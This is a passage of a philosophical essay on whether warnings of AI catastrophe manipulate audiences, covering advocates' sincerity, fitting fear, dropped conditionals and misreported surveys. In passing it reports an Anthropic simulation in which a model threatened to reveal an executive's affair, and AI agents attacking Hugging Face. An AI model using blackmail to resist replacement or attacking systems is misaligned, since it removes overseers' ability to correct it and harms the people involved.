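The second premise, that a sincere advocate regards the alarm as correct, has a different problem. People can believe a conclusion without believing the argument they give for it.

Suppose an advocate named Carol thinks there is a 40% chance of an AI catastrophe. She reached that view by reading technical work on how companies train AI systems, which she finds hard to explain. At a public meeting she says instead that nine out of ten AI engineers fear AI will wipe us out. The figure comes from an online poll that a campaign group ran among its own subscribers. Carol knows this, and knows such a poll is almost no evidence of what engineers in general think, but she uses the figure because it always makes the audience gasp.

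Carol is sincere about the danger, and she may think her listeners are still less afraid than they should be. But she has also led them to believe that the poll is good evidence, which she thinks is false. This makes her a manipulator even by a standard that judges her influence by her own beliefs.

She could reply that her listeners are now closer to the truth about AI, which matters more than how they got there. That might justify what she did, but it doesn't show that she didn't manipulate them. Her listeners will also have nothing else to support their belief if a sceptic tells them where the figure came from, and they may conclude that the whole worry is a fraud.

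If Carol instead found the figure on a leaflet and repeated it without checking, she believes both the conclusion and the argument, so she is not manipulating her audience under the subjective version of the trickery account. She may still be manipulating them under Baron's account, especially if she had plenty of time to look up the poll and was addressing thousands of people.

### Saying what one actually thinks

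Carol's easiest remedy is to give people the reasons that convinced her. Nate Soares recommends something close to this in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thinks many people who fear extinction talk about milder risks because they expect the real worry to sound mad. At one dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest said only that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, and thought the process could begin within three years.

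Soares also thinks that understatement makes people suspicious. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. He argues that politicians saw the bill as an attempt to protect established companies from competition, because they thought nobody who expected everyone to die would ask only for annual reports. A friend who helped draft the bill concluded instead that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares admits that the veto fits both explanations.

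Soares's other evidence is the response to the book, whose title states its conclusion. He recalls that of seven national security professionals he approached for endorsements, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. He acknowledges that this evidence is selective. Most of the famous people he and Yudkowsky emailed without an introduction did not answer, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. The endorsements show that some serious people will publicly support a blunt warning. They are much weaker evidence of how the general public would react, and they do not show whether the endorsers were moved by the arguments or by Soares and Yudkowsky's conviction.

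That difference matters because Soares also gives advice about manner. He says listeners are more likely to take the danger seriously if the speaker treats it as obviously serious, because people are good at picking up social cues. A speaker who really is that confident is being open about her view when she does this. But a confident manner can persuade people whether or not she has good grounds for her confidence. Soares also suggests asking dismissive people what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI labs don't. That is a fair question if the speaker wants to hear the answer, but it looks more like pressure if she uses it to end the conversation and doesn't mention that LeCun and other eminent researchers disagree.

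### Doom as a sales pitch

AI companies are suspected of the opposite, of warning about catastrophe because doing so is good for business. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls this "doom trolling". He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its trucks may soon burst into flames, but that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, the only moral response is to stop building and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

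This may be a good argument that the companies are acting wrongly, but it does not show that they are insincere. People often keep doing things they believe are dangerous. A reader who replied to Newport pointed to the fossil fuel companies of the 1970s, which knew about the risks of their product and kept selling it. The comparison is imperfect, because those companies also hid the risks. The AI companies also keep going because each thinks its rivals would be more reckless. That may be a poor excuse, but they could still sincerely believe it.

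In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) offers some historical evidence for the charge. In 1953 American tobacco executives agreed to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research, and other industries copied them. He argues that AI executives instead draw attention to future dangers to make present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. He notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none of them observed it. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the companies' language about extinction and moments later praised voluntary rules the companies had designed. Within months, he says, she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

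The sequence suggests, but does not show, that talk of extinction caused the weakening. Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret plan is unlikely, and suggests that executives noticed the story was powerful and used it. His comparison with tobacco also slightly supports the case for sincerity. If companies normally protect their profits by playing down their products' dangers, a company that advertises those dangers may mean what it says.

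Other versions of the charge do not require insincerity. Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, because a technology powerful enough to end civilisation can presumably also do routine work such as answering emails. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks a decade of such talk has made the leading companies richer and more powerful. It is hard to know how much money the warnings brought in, because investors could also judge the products. A speaker does not manipulate people just because her warning benefits her employer, but she may do so if she notices that exaggeration brings in money and stops caring whether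 she exaggerates.

Not everyone who makes the charge thinks AI is safe. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published on Pull The Plug's website, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) accuses the companies of "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of their technology. He also calls the existential threat "very real" and gives the example of rogue AI building bioweapons. He complains that people can no longer tell whether a new warning means a catastrophe or a share sale.

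Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, suggests that the industry has promoted a myth of its own genius so successfully that it now believes the myth. If he is right, the companies' sincerity comes partly from their own marketing, and an honest insider would be a poor guide to the danger.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". The timing of his departure is some evidence for this. He told the Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he also suggested a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would be unlikely to raise the value of that equity. Giving up money, like going on hunger strike, is evidence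 that a person means what he says, but not that he is right.

Some reports got these basic facts wrong. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) gives him three years at "the lab", which makes him seem a better witness on Anthropic than he was, because the three years covered both OpenAI and Anthropic. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, made him seem a worse witness by repeating a report that he had been at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most.

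Coxon's reliability as a witness depends on the claim. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology might kill everyone before the decade is over. He was well placed to know what his colleagues thought, and Marcus, who considers the forecast absurd, accepts his account of their beliefs. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon, and another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, said that people close to the technology tend to grow more worried as they become more senior, according to Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'*. Coxon added that many executives sound calmer in public than in private, whereas one would expect the opposite if the fear were a sales pitch. But his claim about developers was too sweeping, since he wrote in the same thread, which NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes at length, that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalised the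 civilisational stakes".

He also wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Many readers probably took this to mean that he had seen Anthropic neglect safety. But he told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, though he feared the pressure to race would lead it to do so. The two statements are consistent, since one can think that joining the race is itself irresponsible, but the thread left out important information that readers could find in the interview.

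Critics focused on Coxon's forecast. Tenbarge complained that it had AI killing everyone by "unspecified means", and Jones that Coxon gave little detail and no evidence. This is a little unfair, because in interviews collected in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he said he feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it, and he cited the attack on Hugging Face as a warning. That at least outlines how people might lose control, but it does not explain why everyone would then die. Marcus says he has never seen anyone who expects extinction explain that step with any sophistication. Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'* reports that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking "your AC guy about climate change".

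A missing mechanism weakens an argument, but it isn't a trick, since anyone who listens can notice the gap. It is more worrying that his best-supported claim lends credibility to his forecast. "The people building it believe it could kill us" is testimony about what people believe, and audiences easily hear it as expert evidence that AI could kill us. It is some evidence of that, because these people know how their systems behave. But knowing how to train a model does not make someone an authority on whether humanity could survive a conflict with one.

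Some supporters of rapid AI development see Coxon's exit as part of a coordinated plot to bring in regulation that favours the biggest companies. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly spread his message, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Even if they helped him plan the publicity, he could have meant everything he said.

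If Coxon believes what he wrote, he did not lie about the danger, and giving up his shares is a good reason to think he does believe it. But a sincere person can still be careless, and Coxon was more careful in some interviews than in others. He told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction" because current models are not intelligent enough. He told the BBC that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future". Both statements can be true if much more capable models are coming very soon, but someone who heard only the second could easily think today's chatbots might kill them.

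Sincerity may even make this sort of carelessness more likely. A person who is sure that everyone is about to die has little motive to check a figure that supports her warning. The same is true of someone who is sure there is nothing to fear. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense". He may well believe that, but he would still need to be careful with the evidence he uses to reassure people.

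## When fear of AI catastrophe fits the danger

An advocate can check every figure and still leave people more or less frightened than they should be. Judging whether she has requires some idea of how frightened they should be. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call an emotion fitting when its object is the way the emotion makes it seem. Fear makes a thing seem dangerous, so it fits when the thing is dangerous, just as amusement fits a funny joke.

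An emotion can fail to fit in kind or in strength. If a man is angry with a colleague who has done him no wrong, his anger is the wrong kind of emotion. If she once took his mug without asking, anger may be the right kind, but a month of fury is far too much. Similarly, if AI companies treat the public unjustly without endangering it, fear of them is the wrong kind of emotion, though anger fits. If AI is only slightly dangerous, mild worry fits, but terror is too strong.

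### Fitting, useful and good to feel

Whether an emotion fits does not depend on whether it is good to feel. *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science* (Scarantino, 2016) is an interview in which D'Arms describes someone who has to clean a disfiguring wound on a young soldier. It would be better for the soldier if the person cleaning it felt no disgust, but the wound would still be disgusting. D'Arms and Jacobson call it the "moralistic fallacy" to infer that an emotion does not fit because it would be wrong to feel it, or that it fits because it would be right to feel it.

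Usefulness is no better as a guide to whether an emotion fits. D'Arms describes someone who laughs sincerely at his boss's joke and later realises that it was weak. His amusement did him some good at work even though it didn't fit the joke.

Both sides of the AI debate are prone to confusing whether fear is useful with whether it fits the danger. A critic may object that fear of extinction makes teenagers miserable or draws attention away from deepfakes. Those may be good reasons not to spread the fear, but they don't affect how likely extinction is. An advocate may reply that people will not act unless they are afraid. That is a reason to want them to be afraid, but it doesn't show that the danger warrants fear.

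We also can't find out what is worth fearing by watching what admirable people fear. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of D'Arms and Jacobson's 2023 book *Rational Sentimentalism*, they deny that virtue is a standard of fit, because virtuous people will not fear everything that is fearsome. A brave firefighter may walk calmly into a building that is about to collapse. Similarly, an AI researcher may be calm because she has concluded that AI is safe or because she is brave.

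Vida Yao draws the line between morality and fit less sharply, arguing that many basic and familiar ways of morally assessing emotions escape D'Arms and Jacobson's objection. If she is right, some moral criticisms of fearing AI may be more relevant than they allow. But the complaint that the fear makes teenagers miserable is about the fear's effects, and it is hard to see how those effects could be evidence about the danger.

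### What fitting fear of AI would require

Fear of an AI catastrophe is fitting only if the danger is real, the catastrophe is likely enough to be worth fearing, and the fear is in proportion to the danger.

A danger can be real even if the harm never comes. Someone who plays Russian roulette and survives was right to be afraid. Likewise, the people who feared AI in 2026 may have been right to even if humanity is still flourishing in 2100, because humanity may have been lucky or their warnings may have worked. The fear must also be about the right thing. Coxon's forecast concerns models far more capable than today's, so even if it is correct, a person who thinks the chatbot on her phone is about to kill her fears the wrong thing.

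D'Arms says that a dangerous prospect has to be "sufficiently likely and sufficiently bad". People occasionally choke on cherries, but if that made cherries dangerous, nearly everything would be dangerous. He imagines a rational alien without emotions who would fully understand harms and probabilities but wouldn't see why humans pick out some level of risk and call everything above it dangerous. The alien would adjust his behaviour smoothly as the risk rose. D'Arms concludes that when we call something dangerous, we are judging that it merits fear. Parents who agree on how often heading a football causes concussion can therefore disagree about whether heading is dangerous for children.

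If D'Arms is right, two people could agree that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% and still disagree about whether to be afraid, and no further fact about AI would settle their disagreement. In *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?*, Berker (2025) challenges the claim behind this view, that nobody can say when fear fits without appealing to fear itself. If Berker's challenge succeeds, the facts about harm and probability might settle whether fear fits. Even on D'Arms's view, people can ask each other to be consistent. A father who forbids his daughter to head the ball because of a small risk of concussion, but shrugs at a 1% chance that everyone will die, can be asked why he treats the two risks differently.

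Proportionate fear is harder to judge for extinction than for other harms because the loss is so large. Risk assessors usually multiply the size of a loss by its probability, as Bareis and colleagues note. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths. If fear should be proportional to that number, even a 1% risk merits more fear than most wars, and probably more than anyone could feel for long. If it should instead be proportional to the danger to oneself and the people one loves, a 1% risk of extinction merits about as much fear as any other 1% risk of losing all of them. I know of no agreed way to choose between these standards, and people who agree on the probability but use different standards will disagree about how much fear is too much.

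Bareis and colleagues doubt that anyone can apply the usual formula to fear of AI catastrophe. They think that nobody can prove or disprove forecasts of uncontrollable AI, and that we can only judge how plausible they are. If so, it would be difficult to say with any confidence that a moderate fear of AI is too strong or too weak. Critics could still object to extremes, such as a campaigner telling people that they will certainly be dead by Christmas.

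### Two neighbours and one leaflet

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists heightening someone's fear to change her mind among tactics that "could reasonably be called manipulation", but adds that whether some of them count may depend on details. With AI, one such detail is how large the danger is.

Suppose a campaign group delivers a leaflet to every home on a street. The leaflet accurately describes the attack on Hugging Face and argues that more capable agents could permanently escape human control. Its readers become about as frightened as they would be if a doctor told them they had a one-in-four chance of dying from an illness.

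Ruth thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is about 25%. She gives a lot of weight to the fear among people who build these systems, to how quickly the systems have improved, and to the fact that AI agents have already attacked a real company. Daniel puts the chance at one in a thousand. He gives more weight to the lack of a convincing account of how everyone would die, and to the many past predictions of doom that proved wrong. Both know all of these facts but disagree about which matter most, and they have no record of earlier superintelligences to check their judgement against.

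Ruth and Daniel may both be reasoning well, although they cannot both be right about the danger. A hiker who jumps back from a realistic rubber snake has a reasonable fear, but it does not fit the danger because the snake is harmless. Daniel could think the same of Ruth's fear of AI.

Ruth and Daniel will probably disagree about the leaflet too, as viewers would about the bedtime advertisement. Ruth will think it leaves people with about the right amount of fear, while Daniel will think it leaves them hundreds of times more frightened than they should be. If he judges fear by the actual danger, he may call the leaflet manipulative.

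Ruth and Daniel disagree about the risk, but they should object equally strongly to a lie. If the leaflet had falsely claimed that the agents who attacked Hugging Face had killed someone, Ruth should object even if she thought the lie had brought her neighbours' fear closer to the right level.

### Dropping the "if"

A message can also exaggerate a danger without containing a false number. Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone will build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if someone does. Suppose also that no other kind of AI could cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is then

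0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or 30%.

An advocate who tells a crowd that there is "a 50% chance AI will destroy us" has quoted the second figure but left out the condition. Her listeners will think the risk is 50%, when her own estimates imply 30%.

Dropping the "if" multiplies the stated risk by one divided by the chance that someone builds superintelligence. If that chance is 60%, the crowd hears a figure about 1.7 times too high. If it were 10%, the overall risk would be 5% and the crowd would hear a figure ten times too high. For an advocate who is sure that companies will succeed, leaving out the "if" barely changes the figure, which may be why people who expect superintelligence soon leave it out without noticing.

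The 50% figure is still the right one for a legislator deciding whether to ban superintelligence, because it is the risk if someone builds it. But a parent wondering how afraid to be for her children needs the 30% figure, which also accounts for the chance that no one does. If a campaign won a ban that cut the chance of building superintelligence from 60% to 20%, the overall risk would fall from 30% to 10%, even though the technology was no safer. A fear that fit the risk before the ban would then be too strong.

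People who want to reassure the public can make the opposite mistake. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause extinction or something comparable, so they have presumably already allowed for the chance that nobody builds anything so powerful. Someone who multiplied the 10% median by a 60% chance of superintelligence would count that doubt twice and arrive at 6%.

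The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional, so a reader who thinks that nobody will build superintelligence this century can accept it without being worried. But according to the title, catastrophe is certain once someone has built superintelligence. Yudkowsky's published estimate of more than 95% suggests that this is close to what he believes. A reader who believes the title and sees a 60% chance that someone will build superintelligence should also put the overall risk of catastrophe at 60%. If the chance of catastrophe once it is built is only 50%, the overall risk is 30%, half of what the title implies.

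The title omits a second condition of the book's argument, that the superhuman AI is built with present methods. This matters for policy because the argument leaves room for a safer way of building superintelligence later, which the title rules out. The authors could fairly answer that a title has to be short and that they state the condition inside, but many more people will see the title than read the book.

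Keeping the word "if" may also not be enough, because people tend to lose sight of it, which Nordmann calls a "radical foreshortening of the conditional". A writer can reduce this danger by giving both the chance that someone builds superintelligence and the chance of catastrophe if they do, so that readers can replace either number with their own.

### "The AI Dilemma"

In April 2023 Tristan Harris, known for the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, shared a video, "The AI Dilemma", in which he and Aza Raskin warned about new AI systems. They cited a survey three times, saying that half of the more than 700 leading academics and researchers in it had put the chance of human extinction from future AI at 10% or more. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, Weiss-Blatt called this claim false and accused the presenters of using "manipulation and scare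 tactics".

The figure came from an earlier AI Impacts survey. Its organisers had contacted people who attended two machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) responded. Weiss-Blatt went through the anonymised answers and found that only 149 people had answered a question about AI causing extinction, and 162 a similar question about humans failing to control AI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that just 81 people had given an answer of 10% or more.

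Since 81 is half of 162, "half" was presumably correct for the people who answered the question about control. Applying it to "over 700" people was misleading, because most of them had not answered that question. The small sample matters less than Weiss-Blatt suggests, however. If the organisers chose the 162 at random from everyone who responded, the share of all 738 who would have answered 10% or more probably lay between about 43% and 57%. The 83% who never responded are a bigger problem, because nobody knows what they think, and a larger sample with the same response rate would not have helped.

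The presenters also misstated what the survey had asked. Both questions were about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and neither gave a date. Harris promoted the video with a picture of a crashed aeroplane and the claim that "50% thought there was a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES". Some respondents may have been thinking mainly of people losing power to machines, which would be terrible but would not necessarily kill everyone. The picture also suggested immediate danger, though respondents could have had any century in mind.

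A podcast interviewer asked Katja Grace, who led the survey, whether anyone should pay attention to its results, given how much they varied with the wording of the question and with where respondents had studied. She replied that results can be "very noisy" and still be good evidence when averaged. Averaging does reduce random noise, but it does not remove a bias that runs through the whole sample, such as sceptics being less willing to take part. The median in the larger AI Impacts survey of December 2024 was also 10%, so the figure was probably not a fluke of having only 162 answers, but that survey had a low response rate too.

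Weiss-Blatt adds that AI Impacts took money from organisations worried about AI and that its researchers had worked for some of them. She compares this to an anti-vaccine activist studying vaccine safety. These connections justify checking the survey, as she did, but they are not evidence of any particular error.

Her evidence shows that the presenters overstated the survey's findings, and even someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous can accept that. Whether they also left viewers too frightened depends on how dangerous AI is. A viewer who came away believing in a 10% chance of extinction would be far too frightened if Daniel's estimate is right, and not frightened enough if Ruth's is.

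The presenters also may not have meant to mislead anyone, though the headline alleges that they did. Weiss-Blatt quotes Harris telling an interviewer in 2022 that outrageous and inflammatory language gets people to share things more. He evidently knew how such language spreads, but he could still have thought that viewers ought to be alarmed.

### What frightening messages do to people

For decades, researchers have run experiments on fear appeals, many of them about health. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who received a frightening message with a suitable comparison group, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

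On average the frightening messages worked, but the effect was modest, at 0.29 standard deviations. The average person in the frightened group moved further in the intended direction than about 61% of the comparison group. The messages worked better when they described the harm as severe and the audience as especially vulnerable, and when the recommended action was to be done once rather than repeatedly. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired.

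The messages also worked better when they told people what they could do about the threat. This is difficult for advocates who warn of AI catastrophe, because no member of the public can do much about superintelligence alone, whereas a smoker can reduce her own risk by quitting. Advocates can ask people to sign a petition or write to a representative, and the finding about single actions gives some reason to expect fear to produce signatures more easily than years of volunteering. They may also be tempted to exaggerate how much a signature will achieve. Someone who says "sign this and we can stop it" might mislead people about the remedy even if they describe the danger accurately.

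Results about smoking or seat belts may not carry over to AI, since people can see the victims of smoking. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited US residents without a background in computing. One group of 97 people read a packet that the researchers called "Doomsday", which contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks by Hendrycks and colleagues, a newspaper article about Hinton's warnings when he left Google, and Anthropic's report of a simulation in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading.

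Their view of AI's effect on society worsened by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. The evidence for both changes was strong. The data on AI's effect on society were over 147,000 times as likely if people's views had changed as if they had not, and the data on safety testing were about 37 times as likely.

The result for loss of control, the question closest to AI catastrophe, was inconclusive. Agreement that humans might lose control of AI fell slightly, by 0.14 points, after people read the Doomsday packet. But Hou and colleagues used different questions on this topic before and after the reading, and agreement fell more, by 0.29 to 0.75 points, in the four groups that read neutral articles about AI. The later questions may have been harder to agree with. If so, the packet may have made people more worried about losing control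 than they would otherwise have been, though the researchers did not test that comparison. The question about AI's effect on society does not have this problem because its wording stayed the same.

Hou and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms, for instance by writing that a model "thinks", changes what readers believe about it. They found little or no immediate effect. This is relevant to another of Weiss-Blatt's complaints about "The AI Dilemma", that the presenters inflated the threat by calling AI systems "Gollem-class", after the clay creature of Jewish folklore. The experiment suggests that human-sounding language affects readers less than critics fear, at least in one sitting. But it compared mild differences of wording in neutral articles, so the finding may not apply to language as dramatic as "Gollem-class".

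Hou and colleagues did not measure fear, so they cannot say whether the Doomsday packet worked by frightening people or by telling them things they didn't know. Someone who had never heard of the blackmail simulation might reasonably lose some confidence in safety testing without feeling afraid. They also measured opinions only once, straight after the reading, and people may have returned to their old views within a week.

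Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not show that the fear fits the danger. The same people could read the same packet, with the same evidence available, in a world where AI will become dangerous in a decade and in one where it never will. The packet would change opinions by the same amount in both worlds, but the fear it caused would fit only in the first. A message that changed no one's mind could also describe a real danger. And since messages tend to work better when they make a harm look severe and close, an advocate who judges them only by their effect has a reason to exaggerate, regardless of the truth.

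People's behavior after they are frightened may be more informative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emotion, the philosopher Michael Brady thinks that emotions often prompt us to look for information about whether they fit. Someone nervous about giving a wedding toast may stop to ask whether anything bad is likely to happen. Fear can also push people into acting before they have considered what they know, so an advocate who frightens people and then demands a signature within the minute gives them little chance to check whether their fear fits. Researchers could test this for fear of AI by showing people a frightening message, giving them the best replies to it and a few days to think, and then asking how worried they still were. The results would show whether the fear depended on people not having heard the other side, though not how dangerous AI is.

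## Appeals to children and parental love

Some widely seen warnings of AI catastrophe make people afraid for their children rather than for themselves. One is in the trailer for *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary that opened in American cinemas in March 2026. Daniel Roher, one of the film's two directors, was about to become a father and wanted to know whether this was a good time to have a child, according to *‘The AI Doc’ trailer* (2026). In the trailer, Tristan Harris, who co-presented "The AI Dilemma", tells him about people working on AI risk who "don't expect their children to make it to high school". TechRepublic's *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity* reports that the audience at a Sundance preview reacted audibly to the line. The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside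 a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

Eliezer Yudkowsky appealed to parental love in a March 2023 article for TIME, which called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. With his partner's permission, he quoted an email from her saying that her daughter Nina had lost a tooth on the day she saw how well GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, did in standardised tests. "It's all going too fast," she wrote. Yudkowsky called this grief the "insider conversation" and argued that a six-month pause was no answer to it. He added that policymakers had to realise that business as usual meant "their own kids are going to die too".

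### What the two statements are evidence of

Harris's statement is about what some people believe, and it is true if even two people believe it. He doesn't say how many do or how old their children are. American children usually start high school at about 14, so a parent who holds this view expects a catastrophe within about 14 years if their child is a newborn, and within two if the child is 12. Either parent is much more pessimistic than most researchers. Even if AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone within the next ten years, a four-year-old would have a 90% chance of not being killed by it before high school. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, though it gives no figures.

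Some retellings also exaggerated the line. JoBlo's *The trailer for a new documentary about the dangers of AI* said that, according to Harris, most people working on AI risk think their kids won't make it to high school. Coak, in *Are you an apocalyptist or an optimist*, attributed the belief to interviewees speaking of their own children. Harris said neither in the trailer. He isn't to blame for other people's mistakes, but giving a rough number would have made them less likely.

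Yudkowsky's passage has a similar fault. His partner's email is one message to a man who puts the chance of catastrophe above 95%, and readers could easily take "the insider conversation" to mean that AI researchers in general were grieving for their children. In his defence, the passage would correct a reader who thought that nobody close to the subject took extinction seriously. He also gives reasons before he mentions the tooth, including that nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI care about people. That gives readers an argument they can dispute, which the trailer alone barely does.

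In an online discussion of the article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader reported breaking down in tears. Another had sent it to four friends who did not work on AI. One friend found it overwrought, partly because of missing links in the argument, but still favoured safeguards.

### Why mention children at all

Extinction would kill every child alive, so a description that left children out would be incomplete. Children also cannot vote and have no say in what AI companies build. Yudkowsky makes this point when he writes that children "did not choose this".

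Parents have special duties to their own children. Most people think a father should do more to protect his daughter than to protect a stranger's, and would think less of him if he cared only about the total number of deaths. These duties often compete with the needs of other families, since he can't spend the same money on both, but they compete much less when the danger is extinction, because anything that saves his daughter from it saves other children too.

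Appeals to parental love can also make people notice things. A mother may have known for months that the median AI researcher gives a 10% chance of catastrophe without connecting that figure with her own daughter. If the story of the tooth makes her connect them, it has filled a gap in her thinking, much as a picture of a diseased lung might for a smoker. Even under the trickery account, which counts misdirecting attention as manipulation, she has no grounds for complaint if she was paying the danger too little attention before.

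### Too much attention to a true thing

But people can also pay too much attention to a true and important fact. The same mother might be deciding whether to sign a petition for a pause in AI development. She needs to consider how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, whether a pause would make it less likely, and what people would lose through the delay. Thinking of her daughter mainly helps her judge how bad a catastrophe would be. If she is so upset that she never asks whether a pause would work, she may judge the petition less accurately than she would have without the story, even though she has believed nothing false.

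It is hard to say how much attention is right. Nobody can give a 10% risk a tenth of her attention, and a parent who thinks about her child's death all day may still estimate its probability sensibly. It is more practical to ask whether the appeal lets parents weigh other considerations. A campaigner could tell the story of the tooth and then explain the best objections to a pause. If he leaves them out because he knows worried parents won't ask, he is exploiting their love to keep them from thinking about relevant objections.

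People who want faster progress appeal to children too. Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE competitions, mentions "children born today" while making the optimistic case in the same documentary. He and others argue that AI could speed up medical breakthroughs. If they are right, some sick children might die because of a pause. A mother's love gives her a strong reason to want the right policy on AI, but she can't work out which policy that is from love alone.

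An advocate who says "If you loved your children, you would act" assumes that AI seriously endangers the listener's children and that the action would help, but gives no evidence for either. A campaign against vaccines could use the same sentence. A father who puts the risk at one in a million can love his children as much as anyone and still decline to sign a petition. But the guilt trip makes his love the topic instead of his estimate, and he may sign just to avoid that conversation.

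Yudkowsky's remark about policymakers' children is different because it states the disputed claim outright, so a policymaker who thinks the claim is false knows what to deny. She could fairly object that he presents it as certain when few experts are close to certain, but that objection concerns how much fear the evidence supports.

### Replacing the children with adults

One way to test what children add to an argument is to replace them with adults and see whether it is still as strong. Harris could have said that he knows people working on AI risk who don't expect to be alive in 14 years. That would have been about as good a reason to worry about AI, but less moving, and it would probably have drawn a smaller reaction at Sundance. Yudkowsky's main argument doesn't depend on children either, since it concerns what a superhuman AI would do to everybody.

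An argument can pass this substitution test and still be bad, because a misleading claim about adults is still misleading. An appeal can also fail the test without being manipulative. "Slow down, your daughter is in the back" loses some of its force if the passenger is a colleague, but the driver's duty to his daughter is a real reason to slow down, and the substitution removes that reason along with the sentiment.

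Replacing the children in an appeal with adults can also remove reasons for concern. A five-year-old who would otherwise live to 85 stands to lose 80 years, twice as many as a 45-year-old who would also live to 85. The date of the catastrophe matters too. If it comes in 50 years, most of today's parents will already have died of something else, but many of their children will still be alive. If a parent cares about the distant future mainly because of her children, replacing them with people her own age would remove most of her reason to worry.

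If an argument fails the test, its defender should be able to name the reason it lost when the references to children were removed. A parent's duty or the number of years of life at stake would be a good answer, but the fact that mentioning children makes people cry more would not.

### "Daisy"

Lyndon Johnson's "Daisy" advertisement against Barry Goldwater shows what the test can and can't reveal. It ran only once as a paid spot, on 7 September 1964, according to The Living Room Candidate's *1964 Johnson VS. Goldwater*. History News Network puts its audience at an estimated 50 million voters. A small girl miscounts as she picks petals, a man's voice counts down from ten, and the camera closes in on her eye until a nuclear explosion fills the screen. Johnson then says, "These are the stakes".

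The advertisement's argument is that nuclear war would be terrible, so people should vote for the candidate less likely to start one. The argument would be the same if the girl were replaced with a farmer picking apples, and neither is evidence that this candidate is Johnson. *The 1964 Campaign Ad That Leveraged Cold War Fears* (Greenspan, 2024) points out that the advertisement never mentions Goldwater. Viewers had to make the connection to him themselves, and some could do so from his statements in favour of using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam.

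Viewers of Johnson's "Daisy" ad already knew that nuclear weapons existed and what they did to cities. An equally short film about AI would have to leave much more unsupported, including the claims that AI could kill everyone and that the proposed policy would prevent it. A film-maker who copied "Daisy" would therefore rely more than Johnson's campaign did on viewers' feelings for the child to make up for missing evidence.

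According to TIME, the campaign followed "Daisy" with an advertisement that showed a girl with an ice cream cone while a voice talked about radioactive chemicals. The advertisement might have been less effective with an adult. If such chemicals harm children more than adults, the girl's age is part of the argument.

### Whether one child moves people more than a number

People are more willing to help a specific person than an anonymous group, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. In an experiment reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006), researchers paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each for an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters described hunger in Africa with statistics. Others had a picture and a short description of one girl. People who got the statistics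 gave an average of $1.17, while those who read about the girl gave $2.83.

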